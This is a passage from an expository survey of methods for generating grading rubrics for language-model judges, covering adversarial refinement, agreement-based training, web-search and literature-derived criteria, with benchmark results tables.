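If strong answers pass 80% of the time and weak ones 30%, the edge is 0.5. The draft with the highest average edge becomes the starting rubric. The method then adds criteria in four steps. First, it takes missing ones from the other four drafts. Second, it checks that the rubric covers everything stated in the prompt. Third, the model writes deliberately bad answers, a reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists their defects, and any defect the rubric doesn't cover becomes a criterion. Fourth, the model writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric, and the reviewer lists what is still missing.

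Finally, the method removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. The whole process can then run again on the remaining criteria.

The test used GPT-5.1 as the generator, Llama-3.1-8B as the weak model and GPT-5 mini as the judge. It covered four benchmarks with expert rubrics. For each task, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight other models, first by the generated rubric and then by the expert one. They compared the two orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages after each step of the first round were:

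| Step | Rank correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A single draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Add criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Add requirements stated in the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Add faults found in bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Add omissions found in answers written to the rubric | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Remove misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

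Writing five draft rubrics, choosing the best and borrowing from the rest added almost nothing. More than half of the total gain came from showing the model bad answers. The steps always ran in this order, so the table can't show how much the bad answers would have helped on their own, but it suggests that a model finds more gaps by looking at a flawed answer than by writing another rubric.

A second round raised the correlation to 0.428. Recursive decomposition reached 0.393 in the same test, and an agent free to design its own procedure averaged 0.318. Even the best of these results shows considerable disagreement with the experts, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review the generated rubrics.

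The generator also received expert-written step-by-step reasoning for PRBench and expert-written example answers for HealthBench, so only the other two of the four benchmarks test criteria drawn purely from the model. On ACE, a set of 80 consumer tasks, Rubricon scored 0.385 and recursive decomposition 0.316. On the 28 tasks from ProfBench, which covers professional subjects, the scores were 0.424 and 0.394, with standard errors of about 0.08, so Rubricon's lead there could easily be due to chance.

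RubricArmor, a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, needs only the prompt. It goes further in looking for bad answers, because an answer counts as a successful attack only if it satisfies every criterion in the current rubric. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer names Paris, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. A separate check must confirm that the defect is real and serious. The model then revises the rubric, and the revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row bring no accepted revision.

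On the nine sets of answer pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly. The weaker version of recursive decomposition, which uses equal weights, reached 72.1%. During RubricArmor's process, the number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on JudgeBench, so most of the improvement must have come from better criteria. Recursive decomposition, in contrast, relies on having many criteria.

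Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tested which part of the attack matters. In one version, the model described possible defects without writing an answer that had them, which is ordinary self-critique. Accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with no critique. On one set of difficult chat answers, it fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, probably because the model added criteria for imagined faults and good answers then failed those criteria. In another version, the model wrote an answer to satisfy the rubric but did not try to make it bad, and accuracy was 72.8%. The full method improved accuracy by more than these two versions combined, so it seems to matter that the model both looks for a fault and has to write an answer that shows it.

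### Training a generator on agreement between rubrics

All these methods spend extra computation on every new prompt. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model to write a good rubric in one pass. It uses agreement between rubrics to tell which ones are good without asking people.

For each training prompt, the generator samples eight rubrics. A second model, which does not change during training, writes one answer to each rubric. It then grades every answer by every rubric. A broad rubric should lead to an answer that does well by the other rubrics too, whereas a narrow one should lead to an answer that does well mainly by its own. The main reward for rubric i is

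reward(i) = (1/m) Σⱼ (score of answer i under rubric j ÷ highest score possible under rubric j)

where m is the number of valid rubrics in the sample.

This example uses three rubrics for the coffee talk, with scores chosen for illustration. Rubric A covers only how to deliver the talk. An answer written to it scores 1.0 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.3 under C, for an average reward of 0.5. Rubric B covers evidence, structure and some delivery. An answer written to it scores 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8 under the same three rubrics, for an average reward of 0.8. Training makes rubrics like B more likely because they earn a higher reward.

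Three smaller rewards, each with a coefficient of 0.1, refine this signal. One favours rubrics that spread the eight answers apart, and another favours individual criteria that some answers pass and others fail. The third penalizes criteria in the same rubric that give the same verdicts as each other on every answer. Training assigns credit to each criterion separately, so weak criteria are not rewarded just for being in a good rubric.

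The evaluation used 700 prompts with expert-written rubrics in medicine, law, finance and research, and answers from eight models. The rank correlation with the expert rubrics rose at each stage for the version based on Qwen3-8B:

- 0.169 for the untrained base model;
- 0.324 after it learned to imitate about 207,000 example rubrics;
- 0.438 after further training with the agreement reward alone;
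- 0.452 with the smaller rewards added.

GPT-5.2, the best general model in the comparison, scored 0.434. The agreement reward is therefore informative, and even without the imitation stage it raised the base model's score from 0.169 to 0.281. On the three best answers to each prompt, however, the trained model's correlation was only 0.209, so most of its agreement with experts comes from telling good answers from poor ones.

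It's less clear how much of this knowledge came from the small model itself. Much larger models wrote 180,000 of the example rubrics, which came from RubricHub. The second model also contributes knowledge when it writes the answer. If a rubric requires only that the talk "discuss limitations", that model has to supply the limitations. The trained generator's rubrics are also nearly twice as long as GPT-5.2's (1,253 tokens against 647), so some of its lead over the larger model may come from length. GPT-5.2 might have done better if asked for more criteria.

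### Consistency within and between models

Agreement is a useful signal only if models apply criteria consistently. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with five older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model wrote criteria and scoring scales for four tasks: continuing a dialogue, following instructions, summarizing news and summarizing biomedical papers. The criteria, such as coherence or relevance, were for a whole task rather than a specific prompt.

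The models mostly generated sensible criteria. Given only a task description, GPT-4o generated about six criteria per task, and 86% of the distinct ones matched a criterion that people had defined for the task. Adding examples of good and bad outputs lowered this share to 68% for GPT-4o but raised it from 73% to 94% for Llama.

To measure consistency within a model, Siro and colleagues had each model score outputs by its own criteria, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without. The correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.8 in only 8 of the 20 combinations of model and task. For the biomedical summaries it ranged from 0.25 to 0.71.

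They conclude that models interpret their own criteria better than human-defined ones, but their consistency figures don't really support this. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the correlation is 0.71 for the models' own criteria and 0.76 for the human-defined ones. The human-defined criteria did much better on dialogue but worse on news summaries.

Different models applying the same criteria agree much more on some tasks than on others. Siro and colleagues measured this agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. On dialogue, the correlation was 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion from either model. For accuracy it was 0.07 with Llama's criteria and 0.16 with GPT-4o's, and for the correct use of terminology it was 0.

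Some of the drop is probably because the models lacked the biomedical knowledge to check the facts. But agreement on clarity was just as poor, and judging clarity should take less expertise. The intraclass correlation also falls when the items being graded are similar in quality, so similarity among the summaries may have lowered it.

The trouble also occurs with criteria that people wrote. When the models applied human-defined criteria without examples, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.81 on dialogue but only −0.09 to 0.30 on biomedical summaries. On a factual task, a better source of criteria may not help much if the judge cannot determine whether an answer meets them. Stating the relevant fact in the criterion, as with the acetaminophen dosage, helps only if the generator gets the fact right.

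### What the model does not know

Sampling and self-critique can bring out knowledge that a model has but didn't use in its first draft. A model that writes "consider the legal elements" can often list them when it has to be more precise. It can also recognize a bad answer that it would not have thought to guard against. In some subjects it can work out something new. For example, a model that reasons for longer may solve a mathematical problem that it failed to solve in all its first attempts, and then write the solution into the rubric.

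Other knowledge can't be worked out in this way. A model can't deduce which dose a revised guideline recommends, or what a particular journal expects in an abstract, if neither its training nor its context contains the information. Generating more drafts doesn't help either because, by the earlier formula, information with zero chance of being mentioned in one draft will not appear however many are generated.

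Shen and colleagues came closest to a direct test by varying which model wrote the sample answers while GPT-4o wrote all the criteria. On JudgeBench, recursive decomposition scored 62.3% with sample answers from GPT-4o alone, 72.4% with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and 73.3% with both. GPT-4o's own answers were enough to beat judging without a rubric (55.6%), but using Gemini's answers, alone or with GPT-4o's, raised the score by about ten more points.

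Missing knowledge may not account for all of those ten points. GPT-4o may have known some of what it found in Gemini's answers but not thought of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the stronger model, and many JudgeBench questions have a right answer, so its answers may have helped partly by supplying the right one. Variety alone does not seem to improve accuracy. When the second set of answers came from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 60.3%, slightly lower than with GPT-4o's answers alone.

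The generator's own ability made a similar difference in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' tests. On JudgeBench, RubricArmor, with its several rounds of attack and repair, raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite from 62.1% to 73.6%. That was still below the 85.4% that GLM-5.1, a more capable model, reached with a plain request for a rubric. The full method added only 0.9 points to GLM-5.1's score. Part of the reason for the gap between the models may be that the same model played every role except the final judge. It wrote the bad answers, confirmed their defects and reviewed the repairs, so it could find only faults it could recognize.

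Agreement also tends to favour what is common over what is correct. Suppose one of GenRubric's eight sampled rubrics requires the coffee talk to mention that people with heavier workloads may both drink more coffee and publish more, and the other seven do not. An answer that makes this point gets credit for it from only one rubric, so the main reward does little to encourage the criterion. The reward for criteria that separate answers does encourage it, but has a coefficient of only 0.1. Pooling the eight rubrics would have kept the criterion.

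A shared mistake can pass all of these checks. Suppose a medical guideline changed after a model's training ended, and all five of the model's sample answers give the old dose while the weaker model's answers give no figure. A criterion that requires the old dose would fail an answer with the current one, but it would have an edge of 1, the highest possible, so Rubricon would keep it. RubricArmor's reviewer, which is the same model, would find no error in the old dose. In GenRubric, all eight rubrics might well require it and be rewarded for agreeing.

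## Criteria drawn from expert advice found by web search

EvalAgent, a system that Wadhwa and colleagues released in April 2025, searches the web for published advice before it writes any criteria. The search can supply information the model lacks, such as what a journal expects in an abstract.

### From the prompt to a list of criteria

Wadhwa and colleagues don't search for the prompt itself because the results might help with a response's content but offer little advice on its structure. In the coffee talk prompt, most of the distinctive words are about coffee and research productivity, so a search engine may well return pages on those subjects. Wadhwa and colleagues don't report how much worse the criteria would be if they searched for the prompt.

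EvalAgent instead works in seven steps. GPT-4o mini does everything except the search:

1. Write three search queries that ask for practical writing advice. For the coffee talk, one of them is "how to write an engaging talk".
2. Retrieve 30 pages for each query from Google and rate each page twice. The first rating, from 1 to 5, covers apparent expertise, the site's reputation, clarity and how much of the page is marketing. The second is 2 if the page has specific advice for this prompt, 1 if its advice is only general, and 0 if it doesn't help.
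3. Keep the five best pages for each query.
4. Answer the query separately from each page. The instructions ask for nuanced and even obscure advice, and allow "no answer" if the page has nothing useful.
5. Combine the answers into one list of advice per query, then combine the three lists.
6. Rewrite the advice as yes-or-no criteria for this prompt, and remove any that could not apply to a single finished answer, such as those about revising a draft after feedback.
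7. Score each criterion from 0 to 10 for its relevance to the prompt, and sort the list.

Wadhwa and colleagues show some of the intermediate text for a query about how to write an engaging fight scene. According to one retrieved page, a fight can be quick or slow, and it may slow down at the climax as the character's sense of time expands. The combined list includes the advice to vary the pacing and rhythm to reflect the characters' emotional states.

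EvalAgent is instructed to add new points and delete nothing when it combines advice. A point found on one page therefore counts as much as one found on all five. If one page recommends opening a talk with a joke and another warns against it, both pieces of advice can reach the rewriting step.

EvalAgent rewrites general advice to fit the particular request. In one example, a user asked for a TED talk about returning to work after a long break for family reasons. One retrieved page has advice from a journalist who gave a talk about being homeless, and she tells speakers to tell their own story. EvalAgent turned this into a criterion that the response should include a personal anecdote about resuming a career. The adaptation is sensible, but the search added little because the user had already asked the model to describe their own experience and leave placeholders for personal details.

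For the coffee talk, the criteria include a compelling opening, clear research questions and a takeaway. The search queries are about giving talks, so the pages they return are unlikely to contain findings about coffee. EvalAgent can therefore fill gaps in a model's knowledge of how people do a task, such as the conventions of an academic abstract, but it is much less likely to find facts such as the dose in a revised medical guideline.

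### Revising answers to meet the criteria

Wadhwa and colleagues tested actionability, or how often a model can revise an answer to meet a criterion it failed. They used about 200 prompts from seven datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each wrote answers, and GPT-4o mini checked them against each criterion. When an answer failed, the model that wrote it received the criterion and tried to revise the answer to meet it. GPT-4o mini then checked the new version.

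The table shows the share of criteria that answers passed before and after revision. The figure in brackets is the share of initially failed criteria that answers passed after revision.

| Source of criteria | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt decomposition | 77% → 90% (58%) | 79% → 90% (52%) | 76% → 88% (53%) |
| Over-generated by a model | 62% → 91% (75%) | 65% → 92% (77%) | 60% → 90% (75%) |
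| Web-derived | 51% → 90% (79%) | 57% → 90% (77%) | 47% → 86% (74%) |
| Human-written | 73% → 91% (66%) | 78% → 92% (63%) | 69% → 88% (58%) |

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that web-derived criteria are the most actionable, since they led to the largest rise in the pass rate. But that rise depends on two things:

rise in pass rate = share of criteria failed at first × share of failures repaired

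GPT-4o's first answers failed 43% of the web-derived criteria and 35% of the over-generated ones, and it repaired 77% of the failures from each source. That is an improvement of about 33 points on the web-derived criteria and 27 on the over-generated ones. The models repaired nearly the same share of failures from both sources, except that Claude repaired a slightly larger share of the web-derived ones. Most of the difference in improvement comes from how many criteria the first answers failed.

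A high failure rate can mean that the criteria cover things models overlook, or that the criteria don't belong in the rubric. Actionability alone can't show which. If a criterion required the coffee talk to mention a pineapple, almost every first draft would fail it and almost every revision would pass, so it would look highly actionable.

Some evidence suggests that the web-derived criteria cover real omissions in GPT-4o's first answers, which tended to fail the criteria that annotators found less obvious. In one example, a first-time owner about to get a golden retriever puppy asked for a comprehensive guide. The web-derived criteria that GPT-4o's answer failed included a daily schedule for feeding, potty breaks and exercise, and an explanation of the breed's grooming needs. One of the model-derived criteria it failed called for highlighting the benefits of adopting from a shelter, which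 is less relevant to someone who has already chosen a puppy.

Low actionability isn't necessarily a fault either. Models met more than three-quarters of the decomposed criteria on the first attempt, so the ones they missed were probably difficult, such as exact lengths. A criterion about length still belongs in the rubric if the user set a limit.

Each revision also aimed at a single criterion, and GPT-4o mini only checked whether the new answer met it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the revised answers were better overall. An answer revised for 22 criteria in turn could become long and unfocused.

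### Adding web-derived criteria to the model's own

To test coverage, Wadhwa and colleagues measured recall of human criteria, the share of human-written criteria that a generated list also covers. They used three datasets:

- *Art or Artifice*, with its shared tests of creativity;
- WritingBench, whose criteria a model wrote and people checked;
- Ask-then-Critique, a new dataset in which students in a graduate language-processing class wrote prompts for tasks of their own and then criticized the answers.

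Ask-then-Critique is unusual because its criteria come from the person who wanted the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote the students' critiques as criteria for this test.

| List of criteria | Average number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt decomposition | 7 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary request to a model | 15 | 0.39 |
| Web-derived only | 25 | 0.50 |
| Model asked for 30 | 30 | 0.62 |
| Model asked for 30, then 30 more | 60 | 0.68 |
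| Model asked for 60 | 60 | 0.69 |
| Web-derived plus 30 from a model | 55 | 0.74 |

The web-derived list alone covers less than a list of 30 criteria from the model does, partly because advice pages rarely mention the specific requirements in a prompt. If a prompt asks for an academic talk about coffee, for example, a guide to academic talks is unlikely to mention coffee, but a model given the prompt will usually include it as a criterion.

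Web-derived criteria are more useful as an addition to the model's list than as a replacement for it. Adding them to the model's 30 criteria raised recall by 0.12, while asking the model for another 30 raised it by 0.06 or 0.07, even though the resulting list was slightly longer. The model's first 30 criteria missed 38% of the human ones. The web-derived criteria recovered about a third of those, and the extra model-derived criteria recovered less than a fifth. Adding the model's 30 criteria to the web-derived list raised recall by 0.24, so replacing the model's list with the web-derived one would lose more coverage than it gained.

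The combined list outscored 60 model-derived criteria by more on *Art or Artifice* (0.62 against 0.54) than on WritingBench (0.86 against 0.82). On *Art or Artifice* the combined list averaged 69 criteria, so some of its lead may come from length. Length can't explain its lead on WritingBench, where it had 50 criteria against 59.

The benefit also depends on how many of the listed criteria a grader uses. On WritingBench and Ask-then-Critique, the combined list did no better than the model-derived lists over the first ten criteria, and did better only after that. An ideal ranking would have put the matching criteria much closer to the top. A grader who kept only the first ten criteria in EvalAgent's actual ranking would probably gain little from the search on tasks like these.

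The recall figures are generous. GPT-4o mini decided whether a generated list covered each human criterion, and its instructions let it generalize either the list or the criterion to find a match. In one case, a student wanted a fluid structure that felt personal and heartfelt instead of a list. GPT-4o mini accepted two web-derived criteria as covering this, one about a personal touch and the other about lessons the writer had learned. A bulleted list of lessons would satisfy both, even though the student did not want a list. In another case, GPT-4o mini counted a criterion that the response be concise and clear as covering the requirement that a presentation fit into a one-hour meeting.

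Such figures can change a lot depending on how strictly the judge matches criteria. Skalnes and colleagues found that the overlap between generated and expert medical rubrics fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when they used a stricter matching prompt. The comparison between Wadhwa and colleagues' lists is more reliable than the absolute figures because the same judge matched all of them. Still, a loose standard favours long lists, since each extra criterion is another chance of a vague match.

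GPT-4o mini also ran EvalAgent and judged the revised answers. If it misinterprets a criterion when writing it, it may make the same mistake when checking an answer. Having people check a sample of its matches, or adding a second judge from another developer, would have made the results more convincing.

### Weak pages, misplaced advice and cost

EvalAgent uses GPT-4o mini to judge a page's expertise from its address and text. The pages it kept scored 3.77 out of 5 on average, between "fair", which means moderate expertise that may lack depth, and "good". The sources for the coffee talk included Reddit as well as university sites and academics' blogs. Reddit can be a good place to find experienced speakers, but it is hard for a model to tell them apart from confident beginners.

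The pages' average relevance score was 1.48 out of 2. Pages with no advice specific to the prompt scored below 2, so between about a quarter and a half of the pages must have lacked such advice. Rewriting can make general advice sound more specific by adding words from the prompt. For example, "Use a clear structure" might become "the response should present the research on coffee and productivity in a clear structure", which gives the judge no more guidance.

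Expert advice can also fit the task but require something the model cannot produce. One web-derived criterion for a financial report required charts to make the data easier to read. This is good advice for an analyst, but the models in the 2025 test produced only text, so no revision could have satisfied it. EvalAgent's filter mainly targets criteria that need feedback or several drafts. The ranking prompt specifies a text-only response, but ranking only moves a criterion down the list. An agent that can run code could draw the charts, so whether such a criterion is fair depends on the system that writes the answer.

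EvalAgent's instructions include no explicit check for advice that conflicts with the prompt. Later work has added such checks. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a reviewing model looks for six kinds of error in proposed criteria for writing tasks. These include contradicting the prompt, inventing constraints the user never requested, giving generic advice that applies to any text, addressing length when the user set no limit, and duplicating other criteria. This review would probably remove some of the vaguer advice from EvalAgent's lists, such as being concise and clear.

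Searching also takes many more model calls than asking a model for a list. If every search returns 30 pages and each rating takes a separate call, EvalAgent makes about 230 calls for a prompt with 22 criteria, compared with 31 for writing 30 criteria from the prompt and ranking them one by one. Of EvalAgent's calls, 180 are for rating pages, most of which are then discarded. Using the search engine's first five results without rating them would avoid most of the calls, but might let in more poor pages. With a small model, the extra calls may be acceptable for a benchmark that people will use many times, but they are harder to justify for grading a single answer.

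### Later tests with stronger models

GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025. A stronger model may be able to give much of the advice without searching, but it could also write better queries and judge pages more accurately, so web search could become either more or less useful as models improve.

Several later systems also have agents build criteria or use search to ground them. In *DREAM* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes two kinds of criteria for research questions. Annotators gave them average ratings of 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Such high ratings suggest that the listed criteria are good, but they don't measure what the list leaves out. *DR Tulu* (2025) and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use criteria grounded in outside evidence to train models.

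*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reran EvalAgent with GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the resulting criteria with expert rubrics for 50 questions from BigFinanceBench, 48 from FrontierFinance and 27 from Finance Agent Benchmark. For comparison, the same model also wrote a rubric in a single call. Three other models decided by majority whether a generated rubric covered each expert criterion, first judging the requirement alone and then the requirement together with its expected value, such as a particular revenue figure.

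| Measure | Method | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement covered | EvalAgent | 90% | 63% | 95% |
| | Single call | 65% | 47% | 88% |
| Requirement and value covered | EvalAgent | 24% | 22% | 19% |
| | Single call | 33% | 33% | 46% |
| Agreement with expert ranking | EvalAgent | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| | Single call | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

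EvalAgent covered more of the experts' requirements on every benchmark, so the method can still broaden a rubric when used with a much stronger model. But its criteria included the expected value less often than those from the single call. The last measure, Kendall's tau, is the rank correlation between the generated and expert rubrics' orderings of eight answers to each question. The two methods scored about the same on it, so the extra coverage did not bring EvalAgent's rankings clearly closer to the experts'.

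The likely reason is that advice pages explain how to do an analysis but don't give the result for a particular company. For example, one BigFinanceBench question is about the leverage of QVC, a shopping company. A guide to leverage can explain how to compare debt with earnings, and that advice might become a criterion requiring the answer to calculate the ratio correctly. The judge would still need to know the right ratio to catch a plausible but wrong figure.

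The broader coverage may not require web search. Lee and colleagues also tested Su and colleagues' Qworld (2026), in which a model expands a question into scenarios, perspectives and criteria. It covered 92%, 68% and 94% of the experts' requirements, about the same as EvalAgent. A long and varied list from a strong model can apparently include most of what experts look for in finance. Wadhwa and colleagues found that adding web-derived criteria worked better than asking GPT-4o mini for a longer list, but they tested writing tasks and did not include a method like Qworld.

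Finance is also a hard test for EvalAgent because Wadhwa and colleagues designed it for writing tasks, where a criterion less often depends on one correct figure. The result was more encouraging when Lee and colleagues compared rubric scores with human grading of pairs of answers on ten finance tasks from ProfBench. EvalAgent's rubrics gave the higher score to the answer that people had also scored higher in 20 of 26 pairs, compared with 16 of 27 for the single call's rubrics. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

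Lee and colleagues ran these comparisons to test their own rival method, FinAutoRubric, which searches for facts. Experts write general guidance once. A model then researches the expected value for each criterion, and a second model reopens the sources and recalculates the figures. The resulting rubrics included both the requirement and the value for 61%, 41% and 81% of expert criteria on the three benchmarks. Without the reviews, the share on BigFinanceBench was only 42%, but still well above EvalAgent's 24%. FinAutoRubric's rankings were also closer to the experts' than EvalAgent's on BigFinanceBench and Finance Agent Benchmark, but the difference on FrontierFinance was within the margin of error.

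FinAutoRubric covered fewer of the experts' requirements than EvalAgent when the values didn't count (78%, 45% and 94%), so the two kinds of search have different strengths. It also takes much longer than a single call. Lee and colleagues allow up to an hour of research per question and another 50 minutes for the reviews.

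## Criteria drawn from research literature and medical references

Research articles and medical references contain the facts that belong in a good answer, while advice pages explain how to write one. For a question about how researchers have shortened the training of BERT, an early language model, a guide to scientific writing might recommend citing original studies. A survey article on language models names the studies, so a generator that works from it can require an answer to mention larger batch sizes and explain LAMB, an optimizer designed for them.

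Factual errors in such criteria do more damage than bad advice about structure. Bad advice might lower a good answer's presentation score by a point, but a wrong fact makes the judge reward answers that repeat the error and mark down correct ones.

### From a survey article to a rubric

The BERT question comes from Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHQA*, who turned survey articles from 75 research fields into about 21,400 questions and 160,000 criteria. The dataset is still in use: *RubricEM* (2026) includes 756 of its questions among its tests. GPT-4.1 mini did nearly all the reading and writing, in five steps:

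1. Find survey articles. The team searched leading journals and conferences for titles with phrases such as "literature review". GPT-4.1 mini removed other kinds of survey, such as questionnaires, which left 54,000 articles.
2. Choose sections that discuss the literature in some detail. A section needs at least 800 characters and three citations, and introductions and conclusions don't count.
3. Write a question and a reference answer from each section. The model first arranges the section as a tree of smaller questions and notes which sentences answer each one. The reference answer summarizes those sentences and may not add new evidence.
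4. Filter the questions. The model drops those that make no sense without the article and those that experts would probably answer in very different ways. Only about one section in 15 yields a question that survives.
5. Write eight criteria per question. Four concern specific information, two require an explanation in depth, and two require the answer to cite a particular study.

Yifei and colleagues made three versions of each rubric. For the *survey* version, they gave a language model the question and the reference answer. For the *parametric* version, they gave it only the question, so the criteria came from the model itself. For the *hybrid* version, the model merged both lists, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by importance. The team discarded criteria that cited a paper they couldn't match on Google Scholar, and kept the top eight. About 61% of the hybrid criteria came from the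 survey version.

The generator writes the criteria from a summary by the same model, not from the survey itself, so a misreading in step 3 can become a criterion. Step 4 also makes the task easier, because its filter against varied answers removes many of the topics on which sources disagree.

### How experts rated the criteria

Thirty-one annotators with doctoral-level expertise rated the criteria. They thought that 84–86% of the criteria in each of the three versions deserved at least a sentence in the answer, and that 69–74% covered points whose omission would make the answer worse. The versions differed more in their rates of vacuous, mistaken or unclear criteria, and the parametric version had the highest rate, at 11%. Some of its criteria required an answer to cite a paper that does not exist, so only an answer that invented the same paper could satisfy them.

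The survey articles therefore seem to have made the criteria more reliable but not more relevant. GPT-4.1 mini could already predict what an expert would want to read about, but it was less accurate about who had published what. This may not hold in every field, because a model may have learned less about fields that people discuss less online. About half of the annotators worked on natural language processing and only four on biomedicine, although health is the largest subject in the dataset.

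The annotators also compared pairs of answers, which allowed the team to test whether a rubric helps a judge agree with experts. A direct judge simply says which answer is better, once in each order. The combined judge adds the rubric and picks the answer with the higher total:

total = 4 × (number of direct comparisons won, out of 2) + Σ (coverage of each criterion, from 0 to 4)

With eight criteria, an answer can earn up to 32 points from the rubric and 8 from the direct comparisons. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the direct comparison matched the experts' preference about 71% of the time, and adding the hybrid rubric raised the match rate to 74%. Experts agreed with each other 84% of the time, so the rubric closed about a quarter of the gap.

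I'd be cautious about those three points.

 

Natural language processing, the field with the most data, had only 68 pairs with a clear preference, so the gain could be partly due to chance. The team also always combined the rubric with the direct comparison, so the result doesn't show how well the rubric would work alone. GPT-4.1 mini also graded more leniently than the experts, rating criteria as completely covered 26% of the time, compared with 12% for the experts.

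### Questions and criteria from the same source

The test favours survey-derived criteria because the question, the reference answer and the criteria all come from the same section of a survey. Someone who wants to train BERT faster may have only one graphics card, and a survey-derived rubric won't address that unless the survey does. A question that already names beta-blockers, diuretics and sleep apnea gives the model much of the survey's outline, so the parametric criteria benefit too, though probably less. Experts found all three versions about equally relevant, despite the survey version's advantage.

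An answering system may also find the source survey on the web and follow it. Its answer would then match the rubric's emphasis better than an equally good answer based on the original studies. To limit this *source leakage*, Yifei and colleagues removed the surveys from search results wherever they controlled the search. For the other systems, they checked whether an answer's references included the survey's title. OpenAI's o4-mini deep research cited the survey in 28% of answers and Perplexity's Sonar deep research in 21%.

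According to the paper's text, coverage was higher with leakage in 8 of 13 systems and lower in 5, but its full table of results has these numbers the other way round. The overall averages show that the full table is right. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search cited the survey in 30% of its answers. Its average coverage was 71.3% in one group of answers and 68.3% in the other, and 69.2% overall. That works only if the higher figure belongs to the answers that cited the survey:

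0.30 × 71.3 + 0.70 × 68.3 = 69.2

On this reading, five of the eight systems with web search or similar tools did better when they cited the survey, and the average gain across all eight was 1.1 points. The five systems without such tools answered from memory, and all of them did worse when they cited it.

The advantage looks small, but the test could easily miss a larger one. It doesn't detect answers that use the survey without citing it. It also compares answers to different questions, and questions with an easy-to-find survey may be harder or easier than the rest. A better test would have each system answer the same questions twice, once with the survey available and once with it blocked.

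### Criteria written from a reference answer

Yifei and colleagues' reference answers summarize published reviews. Other reference answers come from experts or stronger models, and the criteria are as authoritative as the answers they are drawn from. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics from reference answers to about 40,000 questions in medicine and science.

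One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full requirement from his base deficit:

40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq

The reference answer then recommends about 150 mEq as a cautious start. The rubric gives its highest weight to two criteria, one for the formula and one for the 150 mEq. But the reference answer never derives the 150 mEq figure, and it cites "safe clinical guidelines" without naming any. The judge has no basis for deciding whether 150 mEq is standard practice or one writer's preference, and an answer that makes a good case for a different first dose fails an essential criterion.

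In other cases the reference answer contributes very little. For a question about boric acid, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from that sentence. Another requires the answer to explain how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The generator copied that word, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", from the question.

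The instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) require the generator to verify the reference answer's conclusions before using them. If a claim is debatable, the criterion should test the reasoning instead of the conclusion. This safeguard could help with the 150 mEq figure, provided the generator identifies it as debatable.

Gunjal and colleagues found that judges picked the better of two medical answers more often with rubrics written from reference answers than with rubrics written without them. However, practitioners had approved the better answer in each pair, and the rubric generator had probably seen that same answer, which its rubric would then naturally favour.

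### From medical references to a rubric

Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, look up medical sources for each new question, so they need no reference answer. Their January 2026 system uses Llama 3.3 70B for six steps:

1. Turn the question into three to five search queries for chosen sites. These include the World Health Organization, the British National Formulary for drugs, the Mayo Clinic's patient guides and PubMed.
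2. Combine the top five results into one block of evidence, and note safety warnings and any disagreement between sources.
3. Split the evidence into atomic facts, which are single statements that a reader can check one at a time. Keep the facts that are relevant to the question, plus every safety warning.
4. Work out the user's intent. This covers how much medicine the user seems to know, what tone would suit them, and which details are missing, such as their age or medical history.
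5. Draft a rubric from the facts and the user's intent, with weights from −10 to 10.
6. Audit the draft. Add criteria for any facts or needs it misses, remove unsupported criteria, and merge overlapping ones until there are at most 20.

The main test used 254 HealthBench conversations. Chen, Maiga and colleagues split the physicians' criteria into single requirements and used GPT-4.1 to judge how many of them each generated rubric covered. They also used it to judge how many of the generated requirements the physicians had included.

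In a second test, GPT-4.1 put one clinically important fault into a good answer, for example by deleting a warning or changing how urgently the patient should seek care. The last column shows how often the judge scored the original higher than the altered version.

| Rubric | Physicians' requirements covered | Generated requirements that physicians shared | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same general rubric for every prompt | 4.2% | 28.6% | 27.8% |
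| Llama 3.3 70B, single call | 6.3% | 30.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, single call | 40.8% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Full method | 50.2% | 29.2% | 38.2% |

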